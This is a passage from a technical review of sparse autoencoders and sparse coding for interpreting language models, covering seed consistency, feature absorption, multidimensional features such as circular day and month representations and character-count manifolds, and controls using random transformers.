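In their impossibility theorem, Nelson and colleagues prove that equally accurate encoders can share a dictionary but activate different atoms. Their proof puts two pairs of atoms in one plane. One pair could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first pair, and also 0.75 times the sum of the second. An encoder can use either pair throughout the plane and produce exactly the same reconstruction. The construction is artificial because it puts the whole dictionary in k dimensions, so it doesn't show that dictionaries trained on real activations fail this way.

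The positive theorem of Nelson and colleagues uses approximate RIP, a weaker condition than the RIP. The inequality has to hold only for the pooled active atoms of two actual inputs, and researchers can estimate how nearly it does. The theorem also requires varied combinations of atoms, including, for every atom, two inputs whose active sets share only that atom, which makes the planes cross. The coefficients within each combination also have to vary in k independent ways. Nelson and colleagues found that their original version of this assumption was too weak, and strengthened it, while formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

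If two autoencoders meet these conditions and their reconstruction error is small enough on every input, their atoms and codes nearly match, up to order and sign. The remaining differences vanish as the error goes to zero. For k = 40, the error must be less than 1% of the activation's length, even with δ = 0. The autoencoders that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.15 to 0.18 on activations of length 1, so their typical error was about 40% of the activation's length. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these autoencoders, though it helps to explain what would make an autoencoder identifiable.

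Nelson and colleagues compared four designs, starting from TopK. AbsTopK allows negative coefficients. The "identifiable SAE" (iSAE) adds a penalty for violating the approximate RIP, and iSAE-ME also replaces the one-pass encoder with five steps like LISTA's. They trained each design several times with different random seeds. For each pair of runs, they matched the atoms one-to-one to maximize total similarity. The overlap of active sets is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

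| Design | Atom similarity, synthetic | Active-set overlap, synthetic | Atom similarity, Pythia-160M | Active-set overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Both datasets had 768 dimensions, and every autoencoder had 4,096 atoms with 40 active. On the synthetic data, which came from random atoms, iSAE-ME agreed with itself almost perfectly, with a squared error of 0.001. TopK did badly, probably in part because it can't represent the negative coefficients in the true codes.

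On Pythia-160M, iSAE-ME still had the lowest error of the four, but now its runs agreed least. For TopK, an overlap of 0.40 means that two runs shared about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token. Replacing the encoder with a classical solver lowered this overlap to 0.35, so the amortisation gap can't be the whole explanation. Nelson and colleagues suspect that different runs get stuck at different solutions. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations aren't exact sparse sums, in which case there may be no single code for the runs to converge on.

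### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran a larger test of the same kind. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights. They then matched latents between the two autoencoders twice, once by encoder row and once by atom. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each matching.

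Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Comparing more runs increased the number of matches slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any other run. Longer training increased the overlap, while increasing the total number of latents or the number active at once reduced it.

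The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. So one run can miss interpretable features that another finds.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, where they report an average similarity of 0.80 between the matched atoms of TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's 42% than it seems, because their figure is the share of atoms that pass a similarity threshold of 0.7. If half the atoms matched at 0.98 and half at 0.62, the average would be 0.80, but only half would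 pass.

Song and colleagues expect TopK autoencoders to be consistent because they enforce a fixed k, as Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires. But the theorem also requires perfect reconstruction, which autoencoders don't achieve on real activations, so it doesn't guarantee their consistency there. In a synthetic test with 16 atoms, 3 of them active, in 8 dimensions, TopK's atoms had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. The 0.63 may be no better than chance, because a random direction in 8 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.68 to the closest of 16 others, though one-to-one matching lowers this somewhat. With 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest match has a similarity of only about 0.14, so the similarities of around 0.8 on Pythia-160M are evidence of real agreement.

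The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a variant of TopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference's long before that, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features have settled. The paper also proves that training on a fixed fraction of the data eventually gives the same features as training on all of it, but the proof assumes that the objective has only one best dictionary, which is the point in doubt.

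They cite a possible explanation from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. This resembles the plane with two pairs of atoms, where the data may fix the plane but not which atoms span it.

### Recovery when the answer is known

Two runs can agree and both be wrong. Checking for this takes artificial data or a proof about a known dictionary.

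In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study autoencoders whose encoder rows equal their atoms. They prove that the true dictionary is the unique optimum if there is one latent per feature, no two atoms overlap positively, and features are so rare that two almost never occur together. In a test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, latents responded to fewer true features on average as the features became rarer.

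When features do occur together, the codes can be wrong even if the atoms are right. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true code is (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The data point is then (0.5, 0.2), and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third disappears. Cui and colleagues present this as a limit of sparse autoencoders, but a solver restricted to nonnegative coefficients would return the same code. The second and third atoms are linearly dependent, so no method can tell from the data point alone how much of each went into it.

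In other cases the encoder causes the problem. Hillar and Sommer's theorem allows many atoms to be active at once, whereas Cui and colleagues' guarantee in effect allows only one, partly because of the amortisation gap. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) improves on this by proving that an algorithm which adapts each latent's offset during training recovers all the true features under a particular statistical model. It also points out that such a claim would be meaningless if the features weren't identifiable.

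Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that an autoencoder can reconstruct perfectly without finding a single true feature. A small example is enough to see how. Let the true features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with nonnegative coefficients, and take three ReLU latents whose encoder rows and atoms are

(1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2.

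This autoencoder rebuilds every data point exactly, although none of its atoms is a true feature. For the point (1, 0), it activates two latents at 0.71 each, whereas the true code has one coefficient of 1. A sparsity penalty would therefore favour the true solution, but reconstruction error is the same for both.

Tang and colleagues also built a benchmark with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each present in 1% of the inputs, and trained autoencoders with 16,000 latents on it. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder row matched it with a similarity above 0.95. TopK recovered 84.9% of the features and ReLU recovered none. ReLU's best matches had an average similarity of only 0.21, compared with about 0.15 for random rows, so its training seems to have failed altogether, and the result is weak evidence about ReLU in general. Tying a few latents to features known in advance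 raised TopK's recovery of the other features to 87.6%.

ReLU autoencoders did worse than TopK here and in Song and colleagues' synthetic test, yet they were more stable across seeds in Paulo and Belrose's comparison. The data and training differed, so these results aren't directly comparable. But a method can be stable because its objective leads every run to the same wrong answer.

### How atoms change as the dictionary grows

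Sparsity itself can lead consistently to a wrong dictionary. In the French legal text example, suppose the model adds d₁ for "French" and d₂ for "law" separately, and the data contain equal numbers of French non-legal texts (1, 0), legal texts in other languages (0, 1) and French legal texts (1, 1). The upper half of the table gives the average sparsity penalty for describing these texts exactly. The lower half gives the same average without the legal texts in other languages.

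| Texts in the data | Dictionary | Atoms per text | L1 cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, legal, both | d₁, d₂ | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| French, legal, both | d₁, d₂, d₃ | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| French, both | d₁, d₂ | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| French, both | d₁, d₃ | 1.00 | 1.21 |

With all three kinds of text, a researcher who chooses m = 2 finds the two ingredients. One who chooses m = 3 also gets d₃, which lowers both penalties. If each text may use only one atom, this larger dictionary is also unique, because the three points lie on three lines and the atoms have to lie along them. But the model used only the two ingredients. The uniqueness theorems assume that the researcher has chosen the right m and k, and nobody knows these for a language model.

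The lower half of the table shows that the same thing can happen without any extra atoms. If all legal texts in the data are French, replacing d₂ with d₃ lowers both costs. The latent for d₁ is then active on French texts except legal ones. David Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose repeat an example in which a latent for words starting with L may be inactive on "lion" because a latent for that word is active instead.

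Tang and colleagues attribute absorption to training getting stuck. They prove that if one latent can cover all the sub-concepts of a concept, such as the breeds of dog, there is also an arrangement in which another latent covers one of them, such as Border Collies, and the first covers only the rest. But the arithmetic in the table suggests that absorption can be the true optimum of a sparse objective, in which case neither better training nor more data would remove it. Ghosh and colleagues found that more data didn't reliably reduce absorption. According to Paulo and Belrose, absorption also doesn't explain most of the disagreement between seeds. They found no sign of it in their autoencoders, though the usual test may not suit MLP layers.

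In a related effect called splitting, several narrower latents in a large dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can split a feature of the network this way and still score well on the usual evaluations. The objective doesn't limit splitting, because adding atoms for ever narrower combinations keeps lowering the loss until each data point has its own atom.

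Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether splitting eventually reaches the smallest units by training a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the atoms of a first one. The meta-SAE broke atoms down into further features. The atom d₃ would break down in the same way, since it equals 0.71·d₁ + 0.71·d₂. Leask and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders don't find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be divided further.

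Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, are designed to keep the general features as the dictionary grows. Each one trains several nested dictionaries at once, and the smallest has to reconstruct the activations on its own. Training therefore discourages a latent for French texts that doesn't activate on French legal texts, because no other latent in the smallest dictionary would make up for the missing activation.

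The remedy has a drawback, which the lower half of the table can illustrate. If the smallest dictionary has room for one atom, the direction that best reconstructs both kinds of text is (0.85, 0.53). This atom is active on every French text, but it contains a good deal of "law". If only one French text in ten were legal, the best direction would be (0.99, 0.11), so the atom contains little of the narrower feature when that feature is rare.

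The Matryoshka design recovered 83.7% of the features on Tang and colleagues' benchmark, about the same as TopK. This is little evidence for or against the remedy, because their description doesn't suggest that the artificial features formed a hierarchy. They also tested activations from CLIP, a model of images and text, using the average activation of each image class as a stand-in for a true feature. The best matches averaged 0.68 for Matryoshka and 0.52 for TopK. This is consistent with Matryoshka preserving broad categories better, though a class average may not be a direction that CLIP uses.

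### Whether images are any different

Image dictionaries also change as they grow. Olshausen reported in 2013 that new kinds of atom appeared alongside the usual short edges as the number of atoms approached ten times the number of dimensions. So the choice of m affects what counts as a feature of photographs.

Different seeds probably give different dictionaries for images too. Edges in photographs occur at every position and angle, and a dictionary with a few hundred atoms can only sample from this continuous range. Shifting all the atoms by a fraction of a pixel should give an about equally good dictionary. So even if two runs both find edges, there is no reason to expect them to find the same ones.

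This did little to weaken the original result, because Olshausen and Field's claim was about the atoms as a group. The dictionary is localised, oriented and bandpass whichever edges it contains. Researchers who study language models more often make claims about individual latents, for example that one represents a certain concept. Such a claim is doubtful if the latent disappears when the dictionary is trained with a different seed, even if the dictionary's overall statistics stay the same.

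How much non-uniqueness matters also depends on what an atom is supposed to be. Two different dictionaries that describe the data equally well are equally good if atoms are codewords, but they can't both be right if atoms are supposed to be the ingredients of the data. This is true for both images and language model activations. The two fields differ when the coefficients are supposed to belong to the system itself. If V1 holds a sparse code, its development produced one dictionary out of many possible ones, and that dictionary is a fact about that brain. The random seed of a sparse autoencoder isn't part of the language model, so a latent that exists only because of the seed is evidence only about the autoencoder's training.

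## Whether a feature is a single direction

In both sparse coding and the linear representation hypothesis, a feature is one direction with a single number for its strength. This suits a property that varies in degree, such as how French a text is. The day of the week is a harder case because it has seven values in a cycle. A network could give each day its own direction. It could also represent the day as an angle in a plane, and then no single atom would correspond to "day of the week".

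### Days and months on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) counts a representation with several dimensions as one feature if it is irreducible. A representation is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or if it is a mixture of separate sets of points, one of which needs fewer dimensions. The paper's example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of a place, and its example of a mixture is the breed of a dog, with one direction per breed. A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates cos θ and sin θ are not independent, since the second must be 0 when the first is 1, and it is not a mixture, since no straight line contains more than two of its points.

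Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping sparse autoencoder atoms with similar directions. They then rebuilt activations from one group at a time and scored how irreducible each result was. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The search found few other interpretable shapes, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether few exist or the method misses them.

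They next tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. The test had three steps:

1. Take the activations on the day's token, keep their five main principal components, and fit a linear map from these to a circle with the seven days at equal angles.
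2. Replace the point for the prompt's own day with the ideal point for another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts.
3. Measure how far the model's output shifts from the old answer to the new one.

In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation. When Engels and colleagues instead tried points across the whole plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. The plane from the autoencoder's atoms also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer's score ahead of the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations. At layer 6, it gave a lead of 2.32, while the directly fitted plane had a negligible effect.

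So two dimensions are enough for the model to identify the day, but it may not do the arithmetic by moving around the circle. GPT-2 has the circles too, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly. A 2026 paper by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts, which would mean that the circle stores the day but isn't part of the calculation.

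### Correlated words

A circle can also arise from one-dimensional features. In ordinary text, "January" occurs near "February" and "December" more often than near "August". Prieto and colleagues found that the main principal components of these co-occurrences form a circle of months even without a network. In their network, which compresses lists of words, the directions for the twelve months formed the same circle.

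Each of those directions stands for the presence of one word, and a linear decoder recovered the twelve values with an R² of 0.98. If exactly one month is present at a time and all are equally likely, the best linear readout from twelve points on a circle has an R² of only 2/11, or 0.18. The circle in this network is therefore only the most visible part of an arrangement with more than two dimensions. The days of the week in a language model could be similar, since seven atoms with suitably overlapping directions, one active at a time, also produce seven points in a ring.

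Prieto and colleagues don't explain every circle this way. They distinguish "presence-coding" features, which detect whether something is there, from "value-coding" features, which represent a number. In one experiment, a network learned the relative positions of pairs of US cities from data in which no pair appeared twice. It developed a map even though the data had no correlations between cities. Keeping only the two map coordinates reduced its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those two reduced it to 22%. Networks trained on modular addition similarly develop circles because they compute with the sine and cosine of an angle.

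Prieto and colleagues would count such a circle as two value-coding features. Engels and colleagues' definition makes it one two-dimensional feature, because the sine and cosine depend on each other. This part of the disagreement is only about terms. Whether the positions between the points have any meaning in a model is an empirical question.

Engels and colleagues had some evidence that the plane in which a model represents the days of the week also represents the time of day. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the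 next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for uncertainty between days, using sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the ring but hardly around it. When they moved the activation around the ring at an early layer, the model's later activations changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the ring is seven separate states, but point out that the names of the days account for part of this uneven change in later activations, and that a concept with only seven values may be unusually likely to look discrete.

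These results fit the original template better than the word "circle" suggests. Measured from the centre of the ring, each day is a direction, and the distance along it is an amount that falls as the text becomes less certain. The atoms for Monday and Wednesday could be combined to produce the point for Tuesday, but their coefficients would have an L1 norm of 1.60 instead of 1, so a sparse code would use the Tuesday atom alone. Under a strict reading of Engels and colleagues' definition, seven isolated points are reducible, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data.

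### A curve that atoms cut into pieces

Character counts are a stronger case for features with several dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit.

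The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to account for 95% of their variance. The count is therefore not confined to a single direction, even though a linear readout predicts it with an R² of 0.985. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, meaning a single number gives the position along it, though it bends through a larger space. Replacing the part of an activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

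Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not do. The first is resolution. Keeping 150 counts distinguishable along one line would require some activations to be far longer than others, whereas a curve can keep them apart at similar lengths. The second is that the model has to compare the count c with the line width w. If each were one number, the basic comparison available to an attention head (a component that matches information between tokens) would multiply them, and the product has no peak where the two are close. If each is an angle, the head can rotate one before comparing them. In the simplest version, with u(c) = (cos ac, sin ac), rotating u(c) by aδ and taking the dot product with u(w) gives

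cos(a(w − c − δ)),

which is largest when exactly δ characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that do roughly this, each with a different δ. The arrangement of the points therefore matters to the computation, which nobody has shown as clearly for the days of the week.

Gurnee and colleagues' dictionary of 10 million atoms describes the curve with ten latents. One is active for counts of about 35 to 55 and another for about 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activates both. Their two coefficients together help locate a point on the curve between the two atoms, but neither measures the amount of a property in the text. The ten atoms together reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near each atom. The paper calls the extra latents a "complexity tax" on the interpretation, because one quantity becomes ten latents with many interactions.

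A circle shows why sparsity produces such pieces. Suppose the data are points on a circle of radius 1, and the atoms are evenly spaced around it. Two neighbouring atoms can reconstruct any point between them exactly, but the L1 penalty depends on the spacing. The last column gives the largest reconstruction error if only one atom may be active.

| Atoms on the circle | Highest L1 cost with two atoms | Largest error with one atom |
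|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 0.38 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 1.005 | 0.10 |

Adding atoms always reduces the error, but by less and less. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports the same behaviour in trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents, and warns that a large dictionary might use latents on a common manifold and leave fewer for rarer features. If only one atom may be active and the error must be at most 0.10, each further dimension multiplies the number of atoms needed by ten or more. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise show that the number can grow exponentially with dimension when only a fixed number of atoms may be active. This could cause some of the splitting of latents in larger dictionaries, even if the model has no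 finer concepts.

An autoencoder could avoid splitting a manifold into pieces by using a few atoms that span the whole manifold and are active together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B with five autoencoder designs, on concepts such as colour, temperature and age. Rebuilding a manifold took many more latents than it has dimensions. In the case of calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues use the term "dilution" for this pattern, in which many partly redundant latents share a manifold without dividing it cleanly.

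They also found that similarity between atoms was a poor guide to which latents belong to the same manifold, and that patterns of joint activity worked better. Engels and colleagues' search relied on similarity between atoms, so it may have missed manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues add that two runs could place their atoms at different points along the same curve, which would explain some of the disagreement between random seeds.

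### What an encoder can isolate

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that curved features are one case of a general problem. Each encoder design restricts the shape of the input region in which a latent can be active. If a concept occupies a region of another shape, no single latent can be active on exactly that concept.

The restriction comes from the nonlinearity. An encoder first computes v = Wx + b, then replaces v with the nearest point in a permitted set. For ReLU, this set contains the vectors with no negative entries. For TopK, the vectors must also have at most k nonzero entries. A ReLU latent is therefore active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, and so is a JumpReLU latent. If three concepts lie along one direction at distances 1, 2 and 3, a ReLU latent that is active on the middle one must also be active on at least one of the others.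 A TopK latent is active only when its entry in v is among the k largest, so its region can have several flat sides, but Hindupur and colleagues show that it mainly separates concepts by angle. TopK also gives every input the same number of active latents, regardless of how many dimensions the input's concept has.

They tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they measured each latent's F1 score, which is 1 when the latent is active on every point in a cluster and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other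 designs used more latents for larger clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder called SpaDE to avoid both problems. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and is active on inputs near it. The coefficients must add up to 1, but any number of them can be nonzero. SpaDE scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. On activations from a vision model, its best latents also matched image classes more closely than the other designs' best latents did.

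The tests support the claim about single latents, but the paper's statement that "it determines what can be seen at all" is too strong. Several ReLU latents together can mark out a region that none of them can isolate alone, as the ten latents for character counts do. The tests also used mutually exclusive concepts, so each input belonged to one cluster. Under the superposition hypothesis, an activation is a sum of many features, so its distance to a prototype depends on all of them. SpaDE's success with clusters is therefore limited evidence that it would suit a language model.

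A solver isn't limited to the regions that a ReLU encoder can produce. But it still represents x as a sum of a few fixed directions, which can only approximate a curve piece by piece.

### What remains after the sparse code

If activations contain structure that isn't sparse, some of it should appear in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and Smith (2024) found that a linear function of the activation x could predict about half of this error vector and over 90% of its norm, or length. So we can largely predict which tokens an autoencoder will reconstruct badly. Larger autoencoders mostly did badly on the same contexts as smaller ones.

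Dense structure is one possible explanation for the predictable half of the error. If x has a component in a subspace that the dictionary doesn't cover, the error contains the projection of x onto that subspace, which is a linear function of x. An autoencoder that shrinks everything by a tenth also leaves a perfectly predictable error, 0.1x. Sparse features missing from the dictionary could be partly predictable too, if their directions overlap little with those of other features.

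The other half of the error is harder to explain, and Engels and Smith suggest that it may be fundamentally different. A stronger inference method, which improves the code for each activation separately, reduced it very slightly, so the one-pass encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause. Predicting it from the outputs of autoencoders at earlier layers reduced it more. Curved features could contribute, because rebuilding a curve in pieces leaves an error that isn't a linear function of x, but the experiments don't establish this.

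Latents that are active on a large share of tokens give more direct evidence of dense structure. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these latents tend to form pairs with opposite atoms, which together reconstruct one direction. An autoencoder with nonnegative coefficients uses such a pair to represent a variable that is almost always present and can have either sign. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of these latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, few new dense latents appeared. If dense latents were only an artefact of training, they should have come back. Each of these variables is still a single direction with an amount, but it doesn't fit the assumption that features are rarely active.

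### How sparse coding changed its unit

Image researchers met the problem of multidimensional features more than twenty years earlier. V1 contains complex cells as well as simple cells. A complex cell responds to an edge or a set of stripes at a certain angle, but its response barely changes if the pattern moves slightly. No single atom behaves this way, because shifting the stripes by the width of one stripe swaps light and dark, which reverses the sign of the atom's match with the image.

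Hyvärinen and Hoyer, in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, replaced the atom with a subspace. Stripes of strength A and shift φ have brightness A·cos(ωu + φ) at position u, which equals

A cos φ · cos(ωu) − A sin φ · sin(ωu).

Two fixed patterns, cos(ωu) and sin(ωu), are therefore enough to represent the stripes at every shift. The coefficients change as the stripes move, but the length of the pair is always A. Independent subspace analysis uses this length as the value of the feature. It looks for subspaces in which these lengths are as independent of each other as possible on natural images, and the features it finds resemble complex cells. A related paper by the same researchers, *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, keeps single components but arranges them on a map, with strongly dependent ones side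 by side.

Group sparsity applies the same idea to a dictionary. It divides the atoms into groups and replaces the L1 penalty with

λ Σ ‖z_g‖,

where z_g is the list of coefficients in group g and ‖z_g‖ is its length. Few groups are active, but within an active group the code need not be sparse. For a group of two orthogonal atoms, the codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both cost 1, whereas their L1 costs are 1 and 1.41. Rotating the atoms within their plane therefore changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. The data can identify the plane but not the individual atoms, so the group is the only unit that could be a feature.

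Chen, Paiton and Olshausen (2018), in *The Sparse Manifold Transform*, went further and made the unit a point on a manifold. An edge in a patch has a horizontal and vertical position, an angle and a scale, so the possible edges form a manifold with four dimensions. The atoms are landmarks on it. If a patch contains three edges, its code may have eight active atoms, because each edge usually lies between landmarks and needs a few of them. Their method multiplies the sparse code z by a matrix P, which they fit to video so that

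Pz_t ≈ ½Pz_{t−1} + ½Pz_{t+1},

where t numbers the frames. Smooth movement in the video then becomes nearly straight movement in the new code.

They used 4,000 atoms for patches of 20 by 20 pixels and reduced each code to 200 numbers. The sparse code varied erratically from frame to frame, while the reduced code changed smoothly and still allowed a good reconstruction. Atoms with similar columns in P were more alike in angle and length than atoms with similar pixels. So the dictionary had sampled a manifold, but the list of atoms didn't record which were neighbours.

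Gurnee and colleagues describe the latents for character counts in almost the same way, as landmarks that locate a point on a curve. For these features, the two fields agree closely on what an atom is, though the atom is no longer itself a feature.

### Subspaces in language models

Recent autoencoders for language models repeat some of these changes. Dalili and Mahdavi's design replaces each atom with a learned subspace, allows only a fixed number of subspaces to be active, and adjusts their dimensions during training. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, the best solution for data containing one multidimensional feature uses a single learned subspace that recovers the feature's subspace. On GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, their design showed less feature absorption than ordinary autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) proposes an autoencoder whose best solutions provably recover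 certain kinds of data spread over several manifolds. On language-model activations and images, it generally gave sparser codes than standard autoencoders without worse reconstruction.

These designs bring the two notions closer as descriptions of data, since a feature can now be a sparsely active subspace in both fields. They still leave it ambiguous what belongs in one unit. If "French" and "law" often occur together, putting both in one plane can lower the group penalty, even if the language model represents them separately. Engels and colleagues' definition might not separate them either, because correlated features aren't independent.

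The two fields also use a subspace for different purposes. In the model of complex cells, the feature's value is the length of the projection, which is designed not to depend on the exact position of the stripes. For character counts, the attention heads compare positions along the curve, and the length contains little information about the count. If an autoencoder output only how strongly each subspace was active, a researcher could tell that the model was keeping count but couldn't recover the count.

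## Features of the data and features the model uses

In classical sparse coding, a dictionary only has to describe its data well. The atoms that Olshausen and Field learned would be features of photographs even if no visual cortex used them. Researchers who label a latent in a language model usually also claim that the model represents this feature and that its later layers use it. A direction that helps to describe the activations is a data feature, whatever produced the pattern, but it is a model feature only if this additional claim is true.

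An activation can contain a pattern because the text contains it, because the architecture imposes it on any input, or because the model learned to compute it. An autoencoder fits all of these in the same way, since its objective rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity.

### What use adds to description

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses some requests. If an activation predicts whether the model will refuse, refusal can be decoded from it, but researchers have to change the activation and observe the result to show that it influences refusal. By this standard, good reconstruction and accurate labels are correlational evidence, because neither involves changing anything in the model.

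Suppose the later layers depend on the activation x only through one weighted sum, y = r·x. Removing atom i from the code then changes y by −zᵢ(r·dᵢ). The autoencoder's objective does not include r. If r = (1, 0) in the three-atom example, the model uses "French" and ignores "law". An autoencoder will still learn an atom for law if legal texts account for enough of the variance, even though changes along d₂ never affect y.

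Interventions can also mislead. The sparsest code for x = (1, 1) is √2·d₃, and removing it lowers y from 1 to 0. Adding d₃ to a legal text in another language, (0, 1), raises y by 0.71. The latent for French legal text therefore passes both an ablation test and a steering test, but the model does not use that combination, since y is also 1 for a French text that isn't legal, where the latent is inactive. An effect on the output shows that an atom overlaps with something the model uses. Researchers need inputs that separate "French" from "French and legal" to find out which variable that is.

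### Dictionaries for untrained models

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so any features in its activations must come from the text or the architecture. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such models as a control. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK autoencoders on several versions of each:

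- the trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix redrawn at random, keeping its mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- a control in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for each occurrence of a token

A larger language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents per autoencoder. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the latent was active on the marked tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The reconstruction measures showed a broadly similar pattern.

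The control suggests that this happens because even a random network usually gives the same token a similar vector each time. A latent can then respond to one particular word, and a description like "the word 'because'" is easy to verify. Tokens in the control have no consistent vector for a latent to detect.

Heap and colleagues also point out that a random linear map preserves sparse structure. If x = Dz and R is a random matrix, then Rx = (RD)z, so the code z is the same and only the atoms change. Hillar and Sommer relied on this when they recovered edge patterns from randomly compressed photographs. Random layers may also make activations look sparser than their inputs. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, the outputs for Gaussian noise were almost as easy to describe sparsely as the outputs for data built from sparse features.

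There is some contrary evidence. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control on a one-layer transformer, and their interpretability scores distinguished the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap was narrower in larger models. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are rare, and so already sparse in the text. Another possible reason is that a chess model has to work out the position of the pieces from the list of moves, whereas a language model is given the identity of each word in its input.

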